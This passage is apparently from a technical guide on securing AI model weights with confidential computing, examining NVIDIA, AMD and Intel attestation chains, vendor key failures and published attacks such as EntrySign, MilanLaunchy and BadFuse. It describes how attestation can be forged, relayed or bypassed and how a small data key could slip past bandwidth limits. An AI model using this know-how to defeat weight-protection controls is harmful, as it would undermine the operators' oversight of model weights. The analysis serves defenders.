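The attestation report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of an item such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. NVIDIA chose which items to measure, because measuring every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical. The report also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board.

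The verifier uses those versions to fetch two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. NVIDIA signs these files too, and the verifier checks them through a separate certificate chain. It then compares each measurement with the permitted values. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state so it can run programs.

NVIDIA makes the chip, writes and signs its firmware, defines which measurements are correct, and reports whether a certificate is still valid. If a developer uses NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, NVIDIA also issues the final attestation result, which its *Architecture Overview* describes as signed.

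Running the verifier locally removes only that last dependency. Intel's Trust Authority service includes a local NVIDIA verifier, but Intel explains that the verifier still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A developer can read the source code of NVIDIA's own local verifier and confirm that it does the comparison correctly. But the developer can't work out the reference values itself, though it can for Intel's TDX module, because the GPU's firmware is closed.

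Attestation can show that a GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA approved, but if NVIDIA's staff approved malicious firmware and signed matching reference values, the GPU would pass. Attestation therefore can't confirm that hardware vendors "did the right thing", although Nertney and Mandakolathur say it is needed for that purpose.

GPU attestation also doesn't check the driver in the virtual machine, even though some of its reference values are labelled "driver". In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a forum user reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver. According to the reply, the values cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The driver negotiates the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU, so the developer has to include the driver in the CPU's measurement or check it with code that has already been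 measured.

### What NVIDIA can revoke

NVIDIA can withdraw approval from a single GPU or from a software version. An IETF wiki page shows separate entries in the reference service for individual driver and VBIOS versions. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to switch to another version if the signing certificate for theirs is revoked. Revoking a certificate lets NVIDIA stop flawed firmware from passing attestation anywhere, but a mistaken revocation could interrupt key releases on every machine that uses that version.

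A developer has to check that these answers come from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* gives a sample revocation query with options that turn off verification of the response and leave out the random number that would tie the response to the request. These options may be convenient for testing, but in production they could let someone who controls the network replace a "revoked" answer with a "good" one.

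### What outside researchers could examine

Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s. They gave only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine because their server didn't yet support confidential computing across several GPUs. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and replaced an encryption library with a version that recorded how NVIDIA's closed-source software used it.

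One experiment tested the firewall between the host and the GPU. An administrator can normally read the GPU's control registers through a 16-megabyte window of memory addresses. The researchers read the whole window four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of each read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
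|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hides most of what the host could read before. But a register that reads as zero may be protected or may not exist, and the scan didn't test whether the host could write to registers. The researchers also couldn't tell what most of the 1,042 readable fields do, because NVIDIA doesn't publish their functions. They called on NVIDIA to explain why those fields need to stay visible.

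They also traced six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. The data passes through a staging buffer in memory that the host can read, so the sender has to encrypt anything secret first. On the route that carries commands to the GSP, NVIDIA's driver encrypts the commands but leaves details of the queue in plaintext. A malicious host could use these details to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers didn't report recovering any weights, and they disclosed their findings to NVIDIA.

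Programs move weights to the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPU computing. This route matters most for weights, but the researchers could examine it less than any other. CUDA's runtime and user-mode driver are closed source, so the researchers marked the route's security as unknown. They could see which encryption keys the software requested, but had to speculate about how it used them.

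CUDA also belongs in the inventory because it runs inside the virtual machine and handles the weights before encrypting them for the GPU. A developer can measure the CUDA files and refuse any version it hasn't approved. That would stop a cloud provider from substituting another version, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the version NVIDIA supplied.

### The inventory for NVIDIA

| Key or code | Where it comes from and who has it | What it does | Can anyone replace or inspect it? |
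|---|---|---|---|
| Root certificate key | Held by NVIDIA | Anchors the GPU's certificate chain | Verifiers would all have to accept a new root |
| Model and provisioner keys | Held by NVIDIA | Link each GPU's certificate to the root | NVIDIA can certify new ones |
| Device identity key | Stored in fuses at manufacture; unclear whether NVIDIA keeps a copy | Certifies the attestation key | Not replaceable, but NVIDIA can revoke its certificate |
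| Attestation key | Derived on the GPU | Signs reports | Changes with the firmware used to derive it |
| Firmware signing keys | Held by NVIDIA | Make the GPU accept firmware | Probably hard to replace on chips already sold |
| Reference value keys | Held by NVIDIA | Sign the lists of correct measurements | NVIDIA can certify new ones |
| Keys for online services | Held by NVIDIA | Sign revocation answers and attestation results | NVIDIA can replace them |
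| External root of trust | Made by Microchip, with certificates from NVIDIA | Controls the flash and checks FSP firmware | Unclear who signs its firmware |
| FSP boot ROM | Built into the GPU by NVIDIA | Checks FSP firmware | Neither |
| VBIOS and firmware for the FSP, GSP and SEC2 | Written and signed by NVIDIA | Start the GPU, protect its memory and produce reports | Updatable, but closed |
| Kernel driver | Written by NVIDIA | Negotiates encryption keys with the GPU | Source published |
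| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | Written by NVIDIA | Move weights to the GPU and start calculations | Updatable, but closed |

### Why the CPU vendor's root matters too

The list needs both NVIDIA's entry and the CPU vendor's. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify that confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. The confidential virtual machine normally requests the GPU's attestation report, may also check it, and then sends the weights to the GPU.

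Protecting the weights therefore depends on both vendors' roots of trust, and neither makes up for a failure of the other. An attacker who compromises the virtual machine can copy the weights before they reach the GPU, and an uncompromised virtual machine will still deliver them to a compromised GPU. How far the GPU's report can be trusted also depends on the CPU's root, and researchers have already used a stolen CPU key to pass GPU attestation.

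### Changes in Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell changes little about the keys and checks. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for one GPU as identical to Hopper's. The main improvement is that Blackwell encrypts the data that GPUs sharing a model exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. On Hopper, one confidential virtual machine can use eight GPUs, but this data is unencrypted.

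Blackwell is also designed to let the GPU read the virtual machine's protected memory directly over an encrypted link, without a staging buffer. That would remove some of the routes on which Gu and colleagues found leaks, but it needs support from the CPU, firmware and drivers. In early 2026, NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both generations. In June, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested an eight-GPU Blackwell server that also used them. The paper found that well-configured confidential inference reduced throughput by only about 1–3%, but it didn't test whether the protection worked.

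The Rubin generation makes a larger change to the inventory. According to NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for its Vera processor, Vera supports confidential computing and is the only CPU with a coherent connection to Rubin GPUs, which lets the two share memory directly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* reports that Vera uses Arm's architecture for confidential virtual machines, which NVIDIA's previous CPU, Grace, lacked. A developer using Vera and Rubin would no longer depend on Intel or AMD, but NVIDIA would supply both the processor that hosts the virtual machine and the GPU that the virtual machine checks.

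NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also promotes confidential computing across an entire rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. The verifier must then confirm that dozens of CPUs, GPUs and network switches belong to the same protected system. In a conference talk abstract, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) list this among the industry's open problems. One risk is a relay attack, in which a dishonest machine forwards the verifier's request to a genuine GPU elsewhere and returns that GPU's report as its own. The weights then go to the wrong machine even though every signature is valid. A developer that plans to use these racks should ask NVIDIA how its verifier detects relay attacks.

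## Work out what each vendor failure would give an attacker

A relay attack sends weights to the wrong machine without anyone stealing a key. Stealing certain keys in the inventories would make this much easier, and some of the code could expose weights even on the right machine. A developer needs to know which kind of attack a given failure allows, because the two require different accomplices and leave different traces.

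### A fake machine and a machine already running

With a fake machine, the attacker sends the key release service a forged attestation report. The verifier accepts it as coming from a protected machine running the approved loader, though no such machine may exist, and the service encrypts the data key to a public key that the attacker chose. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify one, can in principle produce valid reports for any software without having the chip.

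A forged attestation report doesn't let an attacker read the memory of a machine that already holds the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip encrypts memory with a temporary key that is separate from its signing key. The chip creates this key when the protected machine starts and destroys it when the machine stops. Someone who stole every attestation key at AMD therefore still couldn't decrypt a running machine's memory. They also couldn't decrypt a key release they had recorded earlier, because that requires a private key held inside the encrypted memory.

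*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about a spy agency that colludes with a manufacturer. Together they could add a fake machine to a network, possibly without detection, but they wouldn't necessarily be able to decrypt the data on a machine that was already running.

An attacker needs a flaw or malicious code inside the protected boundary, and usually control of the host, to read a running virtual machine's memory. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw in the feature that moves virtual machines between hosts. A malicious host could start a move, leave it unfinished and read the machine's private memory as needed, without forging an attestation report.

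The difference matters less for weights than for customers' prompts. A fake machine doesn't receive the prompts customers send to real ones. But every copy of a model contains the same weights, so one mistaken key release can expose the whole model.

An attacker who uses the vendor's keys to set up a fake machine also needs the encrypted weights, which an engineer at Intel or AMD would normally have no way to reach, and a network path to the key release service. They need the approved loader's measurement too, but that is rarely secret, since every genuine report contains it.

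An attacker may also need the service to recognise their machine as one of the developer's own. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a simple version of this check, in which later requests for a virtual machine must come from the same network address. A rule like this would hinder a stranger on the internet more than an employee of the hosting company.

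### A stolen root or intermediate key

A thief with AMD's root key for Milan could generate a device key on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a Milan chip and sign any report with it. An intermediate key would be almost as useful, because the genuine root key has already signed its certificate. AMD's certificates for both keys are valid for 25 years, so a key stolen early in a product's life could stay useful until verifiers stop accepting its certificate.

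The thief also chooses which chip to impersonate. If the key release service has a list of the fleet's chip identifiers, the thief can copy one of them into the false certificate and the forged report.

The verifier has one way to catch this, which is to request the chip's certificate directly from AMD's Key Distribution Service (KDS). The thief can't make the KDS return the false certificate. The verifier instead receives the real chip's public key, and the forged signature fails. If the thief invented an identifier, the KDS returns an error. A verifier that accepts whatever certificate arrives with the report skips this check.

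Intel's quotes normally arrive with their certificates attached, so a developer would have to fetch a second copy deliberately. For a server with several processors, Intel can look up the certificate by platform identifier only if it stores that server's platform keys. Storing the keys makes the check easier, but it also means an attacker could steal them from Intel.

With a stolen NVIDIA root key, an attacker could forge a GPU's attestation report and present a fake GPU to a genuine virtual machine. The developer's loader would then decrypt the weights and send them to the fake GPU. The attacker would need control of the host and something that imitated a GPU well enough for NVIDIA's driver to work with it, but wouldn't need the encrypted files or any contact with the key release service.

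### A stolen store of chip secrets

A thief who copied the secrets a vendor uses to derive device keys could sign as real chips, including those in the developer's fleet. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) treats it as a general fact about these processors that the vendor knows either the signing key or the secret used to derive it. For Intel, the secrets at risk include at least the platform keys it stores after direct registration. Intel says it deletes the keys after indirect registration. If it does, a thief could not steal those servers' platform keys from Intel.

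AMD's certificate specification makes it more likely that AMD has something similar. AMD says it generates each VCEK certificate on request and doesn't store it in the KDS. It also lets customers request certificates for firmware versions it hasn't released, so that they are ready for the next update. (The same document says elsewhere that the KDS rejects version numbers above the latest, so it is unclear how far ahead customers can go.)

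This theft would be harder to notice than the theft of a root key, because the certificates are genuine, the chip identifiers belong to the fleet, and the forged signature would verify against a fresh certificate from the KDS. The developer's best clue would be outside the attestation report, such as requests for the weight key from the same chip in two places, or a request when the host's records show no restart.

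The damage would be wider with VLEKs, the cloud providers' keys, because AMD manages one seed for each provider, according to Sakurai. A thief with that seed could pose as any of the provider's machines that use VLEKs.

None of these secrets lets an attacker decrypt the memory of a running virtual machine. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's chips create each virtual machine's memory key with a hardware random number generator, so an attacker can't derive it even from the root seed in the fuses.

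### A stolen firmware signing key

A firmware signing key could give an attacker either outcome. To make a fake machine, the attacker buys a server with the right processor and loads malicious firmware signed with the key. The chip accepts the firmware and signs any report the firmware requests. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies malware in laser sensors, describes the same gap in those devices, where a valid signature shows that a firmware image is authentic but not that its code is harmless.

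On Milan, the attacker could also get the keys for every firmware version. Shen and Qin showed why by making a chip accept their own signing key in place of AMD's. They could then sign firmware as version 255, and the chip would give it the equivalent of the root seed. An attacker with AMD's real signing key would not need to replace it, and raising the minimum firmware version would not shut them out. Their reports would still carry the identifier of their own chip, though, so a service that recognises only chips in its fleet would reject the reports.

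To read a running confidential virtual machine's memory, the attacker has to load the malicious firmware on its host, which can be done without a restart. KVM Forum's *Supporting SEV firmware hotload in KVM* (2025), a conference talk abstract, explains that cloud providers want to update AMD's SEV firmware while confidential virtual machines are running, and that the firmware allows it. The new firmware has to take over managing those machines, including their memory keys, so a malicious version would probably gain access to their memory. The attacker would need control of the host but would not need a copy of the encrypted weights, because the machine has already decrypted them.

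Intel splits these powers among several signing keys. A thief with the enclave signing key could forge attestation quotes, because that key gives access to the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). An attacker would more likely get into running machines through a malicious TDX module or microcode.

### Why a version number doesn't identify firmware

Whether the developer could notice malicious firmware depends on what the attestation report contains. AMD's certificates and reports identify firmware only by version number, so a thief's build with the current number looks the same as AMD's own.

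The reported version may also differ from the one that is running. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a command that lets the host set the version shown in attestation reports. Genuine firmware can understate its version but can't overstate it, because it lacks the keys for newer versions. The developer can therefore conclude that genuine firmware is at least as recent as the reported version, which is enough to rule out flaws fixed by that version.

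Because the signing key depends on the security versions, old firmware can't pass as new. Trask and colleagues conclude from this dependence that a platform "cannot misreport what it runs", which is true only in this sense.

Intel reports a hash of the TDX module and NVIDIA reports hashes of GPU firmware, so a verifier should notice if an attacker used a stolen key to sign a malicious version of either. But this works only if the attacker doesn't also control the code that takes the measurement, such as Intel's microcode or the GPU's early startup firmware. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for proving facts about AI models with this hardware, assumes that the H100 measures itself correctly.

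Shen and Qin suggest that AMD could derive the VCEK from the firmware's contents as well as its version. A malicious build would then produce a key that AMD had never certified, and its reports would fail verification. They acknowledge two drawbacks. The chip would lose its current support for attestation after a rollback, because no hash chain would link the keys of different builds. AMD also couldn't release several builds under one version number, as it can now when it fixes a bug that doesn't affect security.

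For a developer protecting weights, this looks like a good tradeoff, because some refused key releases after a bad update would do far less harm than a stolen model. But AMD also has to serve cloud companies, and one with thousands of customers to keep online might reasonably disagree.

Shen and Qin also propose a smaller change, deriving the VCEK partly from the public key that verifies the firmware. This would have defeated their own attack, which replaced that key. It wouldn't stop someone who had stolen AMD's private key, because the matching public key would be unchanged.

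### A harmful update signed by the vendor itself

A vendor could sign harmful firmware because an engineer planted a flaw, an intruder altered the build, or a government demanded it. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* treats a compromised vendor and a stolen signing key as equivalent, since both produce a validly signed image. For a developer, the two cases differ in two ways.

The attacker no longer needs control of a host to install the firmware, because cloud companies will install it for them. If the vendor raises the security version number at the same time, careful developers will require the harmful version. Measuring the firmware's contents doesn't help much either, since the vendor will publish the harmful build's hash as a correct value.

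Malicious firmware on the CPU could write the data key that decrypts a model's weights to memory that the host can read, and an accomplice with the encrypted files could decrypt them elsewhere. Copying the weights themselves out of the machine would mean moving hundreds of gigabytes or more, which somebody might notice, but a typical data key is only 32 bytes long. Limits on outgoing bandwidth, one of the measures that Anthropic lists, wouldn't catch a leak that small.

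### Whether identical firmware protects a single victim

Trask and colleagues used this hardware to test one of Google's Gemini models on private questions without showing Google the questions. They accept that they have to trust AMD or Intel for the closed firmware. But they argue that a cloud operator can't use this layer to target a particular victim, because it is the same for every customer and nobody can vary it for one deployment.

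This argument has some merit, because an operator can't alter the firmware without the vendor's signature, and an attacker inside the vendor who ships a harmful build to everyone risks discovery by any researcher who reverse-engineers it. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantees fail if the cloud provider and the manufacturer collude.

An attacker with a stolen signing key, however, can get the same result without the manufacturer's cooperation by signing a build for one machine and loading it only there. Andersen (2026), in *[RFC v1 6/6] crypto/ccp*, a Linux patch proposed by an AMD engineer in April, lets a host load new SEV firmware provisionally while the system is running, then either commit to it or roll it back. The patch blocks the update if the host is running virtual machines of AMD's older SEV type. The feature is meant for ordinary maintenance, but an attacker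 who controlled the host might use it to install a malicious build for a few minutes and then restore the original. An AMD report could show the same version number throughout.

Malicious firmware could target one developer even if every customer received the same build. AMD's SEV firmware computes the launch measurement of every confidential virtual machine, so a harmful build could detect one developer's loader and behave normally for everyone else. Researchers testing the firmware on their own servers would see nothing unusual, though they might find the hidden code by reading the firmware itself.

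The argument therefore holds against a cloud operator acting alone. It gives little assurance when the signing key or the vendor may not be trustworthy, and AMD's customers can't check whether the firmware is identical in the first place.

### One device key taken from one genuine chip

Theft of signing keys is the cheapest failure to cause, and it doesn't require breaching the vendor. *Attestable Audit* (2026) cites an attack that extracts the keys by tapping the connection between processor and memory, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker can do this in their own building, to a server they bought.

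Sakurai describes an attacker who runs the workload on such a machine while convincing the verifier that the machine belongs to a trusted organisation's fleet. Ordinary attestation can't detect this, because it establishes who made the chip but not who has it.

A forged report can still be traced to one chip, because the vendor's certificate ties the stolen key to that chip's identifier. The attacker can't change the identifier without also having a vendor certificate key. A developer with a list of its fleet's chips would see an unknown identifier and could refuse the request. The developer has to check the list against the identifier in the verified report or its certificate, since separate evidence about the machine's owner or location could come from a different machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes an attacker who runs the virtual machine locally and forwards questions about its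 location to a computer in a real cloud.

A list of approved identifiers doesn't help if the key came from a server on the list, so a technician who tapped one of the fleet's own machines could still forge reports. *Attestable Audit* concludes that the host should be a neutral party with no reason to attack either side, and suggests cloud companies, whose data centres are hard for outsiders to enter. That reduces the risk from outsiders but not from the host's own staff.

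Even where a security update changes the signing key, as on AMD and Intel chips, an attacker who still has the chip can install the update and extract the new key.

The vendor can respond once somebody reports the theft, although Sakurai warns that this may take time. AMD's revocation list may not be able to exclude an individual chip, because standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number and AMD's specification gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. The list appears designed to revoke the intermediate certificate, which would disable a whole product. AMD could stop issuing certificates for the affected chip, but a VCEK certificate lasts seven years, and a verifier with a saved copy could keep accepting it.

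### Falsified reference values and revocation answers

A thief with the keys that Intel or NVIDIA uses to sign data for verifiers can make a verifier accept an attestation report that it should reject, but can't use those keys to produce a report. For example, they could add a malicious GPU build's measurements to the list of correct ones, or make a revoked device key appear valid.

The attacker therefore needs a second failure to exploit. If the vendor has revoked a stolen device key, a false answer to a revocation check could let a fake machine using that key pass attestation again. An attacker who controls a host with flawed firmware might be able to read data from a running machine.

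In some systems, an attacker could get a bad machine accepted without stealing a signing key. The vendor's old answers about which machines to trust still have valid signatures, so someone who controls the verifier's network or local cache could supply one from before the vendor announced the problem. This works only if the verifier accepts answers that old. False answers that reject good machines would interrupt key releases and be obvious almost immediately.

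AMD's system gives an attacker less to falsify because the developer checks the version numbers in a report against a minimum it sets itself. But the developer still relies on AMD's security bulletins to choose that minimum.

Here the developer does benefit from every customer getting the same data. Reference values are public files, so the developer can compare today's copy with yesterday's, or with one fetched through another network. A false entry sent to only one verifier would stand out if somebody made the comparison.

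### The six failures compared

| Failure | What the attacker gets | What else they need | What the developer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen root or intermediate key | Fake machines with any chip identifier; with an NVIDIA key, a fake GPU | Encrypted weights and a path to the key release service; for a fake GPU, control of the host instead | Nothing in the report, but a certificate fetched directly from the CPU vendor would not match |
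| Stolen store of chip secrets | Fake machines that pass as real chips, including the fleet's own | Encrypted weights and a path to the service | Nothing in the report or certificate; perhaps one chip making requests from two places |
| Stolen firmware signing key | A fake machine, or access to a running one | For a fake machine, a server, encrypted weights, a path to the service and perhaps a place in the fleet; for a running machine, control of its host | On AMD, nothing in the firmware version; on Intel and NVIDIA, possibly an unexpected hash |
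| Harmful update signed by the vendor | Access to running machines, or fake ones | A way to get the data key or weights out; encrypted weights if only the key leaks | An ordinary update with valid signatures and approved hashes |
| One device key from one chip | Fake machines tied to that chip's identifier | Physical access to a chip, encrypted weights, a path to the service and perhaps a place in the fleet | An unknown chip identifier, unless the chip came from the fleet |
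| Falsified reference values or revocation answers | Acceptance of a machine the verifier should reject | A flawed or malicious build, or a revoked key, plus whatever that attack requires | A difference from saved copies or from what other customers receive |

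## Weigh the published attacks on vendor firmware and chip keys

Researchers have produced several of these failures on real processors, and their experiments are the best public evidence of how well the vendors' designs work. But the researchers attacked only chips, so their results reveal little about how Intel, AMD and NVIDIA guard the keys they hold themselves, for which leaks and break-ins are better evidence.

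How much a published attack matters to a developer depends mostly on what access the attacker needed and whether the resulting attestation report would have looked different from a genuine one.

### Microcode that AMD never signed

A processor usually checks a microcode update by calculating its hash, then using the vendor's public key to verify that the vendor signed that hash. An attacker who can write a different update with the same hash can defeat this check, because the vendor's signature on the genuine update is also valid for the attacker's version.

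In 2024, Google's security team found that attackers could do this to AMD's processors. Google named the flaw EntrySign and published an advisory in February 2025. Solar Designer reproduced the advisory in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a thread on a security mailing list. According to the advisory, the flaw affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 core designs. Milan servers use Zen 3, Genoa servers use Zen 4 and Turin servers use Zen 5. The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine, and a cloud provider always has those rights.

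Google explained the cause in a March 2025 post, which Solar Designer quotes. AMD had used CMAC where it needed a hash function. CMAC calculates a short tag from a message and a secret key, so that two parties who share the key can tell whether anyone has changed the message. Someone who has the key can calculate the intermediate steps and use them to work out a correction that gives a completely different message the same tag. A proper hash function has no key that would make this possible.

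Every AMD chip must contain the CMAC key to carry out the check, so an attacker who reads it from one chip can use it against all the others. Google considered it safe to assume that such a key would eventually leak. AMD had chosen a key already published as an example by NIST, the US standards agency, and used it from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4. Google's team used this key, without AMD's private key, to make false public keys that passed the chip's check as AMD's own and to write microcode that matched a signature AMD had issued for something else.

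Some people on the mailing list expressed disbelief that AMD had used the example key. In a reply archived by Openwall (2025), one poster suggested that AMD hadn't realised the key's secrecy would matter, in which case a standard, tested value was a sensible choice. That seems fair about the key, since a random one would have delayed the discovery but would still have been in every chip AMD sold. The choice of CMAC is harder to excuse, and AMD kept it through several generations of processors.

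Google demonstrated the flaw with microcode that makes the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. The microcode also marks each number as invalid, and correctly written software checks for that mark, so the demonstration couldn't compromise a properly functioning confidential workload. An attacker would have no reason to include this safeguard. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 for severity and said it could compromise both the secrecy and the integrity of a confidential virtual machine.

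AMD's fix replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. AMD also changed the firmware on its Secure Processor so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load any tampered microcode. Google reported the flaw on September 25, 2024, and AMD sent the fix to its customers on December 17. Public disclosure followed on February 3, 2025, 131 days after the report, although the motherboard maker ASUS had mentioned the fix in its download notes two weeks earlier. In April, AMD added Zen 5 to the affected products and scheduled a fix for Turin servers that month.

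Once the cloud provider has updated and restarted a server, AMD's version numbers in the attestation report show that the fix is present, so a developer can refuse to release keys to machines without it. But before December 2024, developers had no fixed version to require, however strict their verifiers' checks were.

In the conference talk *The Angry Path to Zen*, Kollenda describes loading custom microcode on Zen 1 to Zen 5 chips not patched against EntrySign to find out how AMD's microcode works. Outsiders had little chance to inspect that code before, so EntrySign may help them find more flaws.

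### The root seed of AMD's Milan chips

A minimum version number protects a developer only while the chip's root seed stays secret. To extract the seed from the EPYC 7413, a Milan processor, Shen and Qin needed control of the host's software and the ability to rewrite the flash memory that holds its startup firmware. An administrator can rewrite that memory through the server's remote management controller, so the attack doesn't require opening the case.

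Researchers had extracted these seeds before, but with more difficulty. In 2021, Buhren and colleagues extracted them from Zen 1 through Zen 3 chips by disturbing the processor's voltage as it checked a signature. Shen and Qin extracted the seeds in software by combining two flaws, one in Milan's boot ROM and one in its fuse controller.

The boot ROM flaw, called MilanLaunchy, is that Milan's boot ROM verifies AMD's signature on a firmware module while the module is still encrypted, then decrypts and runs it. Because the signature covers the encrypted bytes, an attacker who can change the decryption key can change the code that runs without invalidating the signature.

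AMD had tried to prevent this by protecting the decryption key with an HMAC, which is also a tag calculated with a secret key. Unlike a signature, an HMAC is created and checked with the same key. All Milan chips share that key, so an attacker who extracts it from any of them can produce tags that the others accept. AMD had made essentially the same mistake in EntrySign, where the check also relied on a secret stored in every chip.

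Milan also lacks a protection that Zen 1 chips had. Shen and Qin found that Zen 1 chips check the signature against the decrypted code, so changing the decryption key makes the check fail. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips check the signature on the encrypted module, then compare the decrypted code with a hash that AMD has signed. Among server chips, only Milan lacks both protections. The Threadripper PRO 5000WX workstation processors share Milan's boot ROM and have the same flaw.

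AMD can't repair the boot ROM because it is part of the silicon. Milan also can't block an old bootloader, so an attacker can always put the vulnerable firmware back. As a remedy, AMD stopped shipping encrypted modules and raised the bootloader's version number. Shen and Qin consider this effective against MilanLaunchy on its own, because the old firmware can't obtain the signing keys for newer versions.

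The second flaw, BadFuse, removes that protection. After loading the root seed, the boot ROM locks the fuses against reading until the next restart, and Shen and Qin confirmed that the lock works. But the bootloader can still write to the fuses, because motherboard makers use that access to tie processors to their own boards. In one experiment, Shen and Qin used it to replace AMD's root of trust with their own. In another, they altered the fuses that hold the seed and deduced its original value from how the chip's signing key changed. AMD had designed error checks for the seed that would have made this much harder, but left them switched off.

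Both methods permanently alter the chip, but they would affect a server in a developer's fleet differently. Deducing the seed destroys the chip's own copy, because burned fuses can't be restored. The server would stop producing reports that match its certificate, which its operator might notice, but the thief could still sign as that chip from any computer. Replacing the root of trust leaves the seed intact, so the server could keep passing attestation as long as the attacker re-signed its firmware.

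AMD responded differently to the two reports. Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy on January 6, 2026. AMD acknowledged it, published a security brief about it, and asked them to wait until May 12 before going public because of the effect on Threadripper PRO. They reported BadFuse on April 8. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket" because an attacker must first exploit MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

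The reply describes the attack correctly, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. AMD relied on the firmware version number to protect against the older flaw, and BadFuse defeats that protection. The older flaw will remain as long as anyone runs a Milan server. A report from a Milan chip can now show any firmware version, including one with the EntrySign fix, and a verifier can't tell whether the version is true. AMD may well be unable to protect the fuses on chips it has already sold, but it could have told customers that requiring a minimum firmware version no longer protects them on this generation.

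Shen and Qin limit their conclusion to Milan. Genoa and Turin don't have the boot ROM flaw, so the attack as published doesn't work on them. Shen and Qin don't establish whether the fuses in Genoa and Turin also accept writes. If they do, somebody who finds another way to run code in the Secure Processor early enough might be able to extract the seeds from those chips too.

### Intel's encrypted fuse keys

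Intel encrypts the secrets before storing them in the fuses, a protection Shen and Qin didn't find on Milan. Researchers at the security company Positive Technologies have spent years removing such protections from Intel's cheaper processors.

On August 26, 2024, the researcher Ermolov announced that he had extracted the root provisioning key and the root sealing key, the two secrets behind SGX, from a Gemini Lake chip, which Intel sold under the Celeron and Pentium Silver names. Intel (2024) replied three days later that the provisioning key was still encrypted. An attacker would have to break the encryption first, and could then use the key only against that one machine.

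Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* identifies the missing key as the Global Wrapping Key, a 128-bit value built into the processor's circuits. Ermolov didn't have it and agreed with Intel that the fuse keys were useless without it. Mithril concluded that the finding was a weakness and not a vulnerability.

That distinction lasted 19 months, until March 31, 2026, when a Positive Technologies researcher posted that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake system. Intel (2026) didn't deny it, but said that the researchers had physical access to their test machines, which lacked current fixes and a recommended write protection. It also said that the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, not TDX.

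Both extractions began with Intel's internal debugging mode. Intel intends this mode for hardware developers under contract with it, according to heise online, but the researchers reached it through flaws dating back to 2017. Intel has released fixes and advises checking that the computer's manufacturer finished locking down the firmware at the factory. The security of an Intel chip's secrets may therefore also depend on how carefully that manufacturer configured the machine.

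Intel said it would update its attestation service to refer to a security advisory for the affected chips, and a notice on its forum describes the changes as informational. This suggests that developers can't count on a vendor to cut off a chip family as soon as its secrets come out, although they are unlikely to serve a large model from an affected chip such as a Celeron.

PT SWARM's *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes in more detail an earlier extraction from Intel's management engine, a separate controller with its own fuse secrets. Each chip has different secrets, but Intel encrypts them under a key that all chips of the same generation share, so the team had to extract that key only once for each generation. It did so for Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, and published both keys.

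The cause was a hardware module that stopped other code from reading a key but let it overwrite parts of the key, which made guessing the rest practical. No firmware update can fix this. The team thought Intel's security model was sound and blamed its implementation. They speculated that Intel had used a cryptographic component from an outside supplier that didn't quite fit.

PT SWARM also argues that Intel's engineers could read the management engine's fuse secrets from any Intel platform, perhaps even remotely, and calls this a backdoor. The engine's boot ROM normally clears the secrets before any later code can reach them, but it makes an exception for a debugging module that Intel doesn't distribute, which the engineers could use. The researchers have never seen the module, so they are inferring this from what the boot ROM allows. The secrets also aren't the keys that sign TDX quotes.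 Even so, a developer could reasonably ask Intel who can sign such a module and whether anything similar exists for the provisioning keys.

Intel's statement that TDX is unaffected is plausible because the debugging flaws are in a few families of low-power chips, but the only evidence for it is Intel's word. Neither notice explains how Intel's server processors encrypt their fuse secrets or whether they also share a wrapping key.

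### Attacks through the memory bus

Keeping machines up to date would have prevented some earlier thefts. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes extracting SGX attestation keys from an outdated PC with the help of PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs. PowerDVD's maker could have excluded the PC by rejecting machines with known flaws, but it accepted them because it couldn't expect its customers to install BIOS updates.

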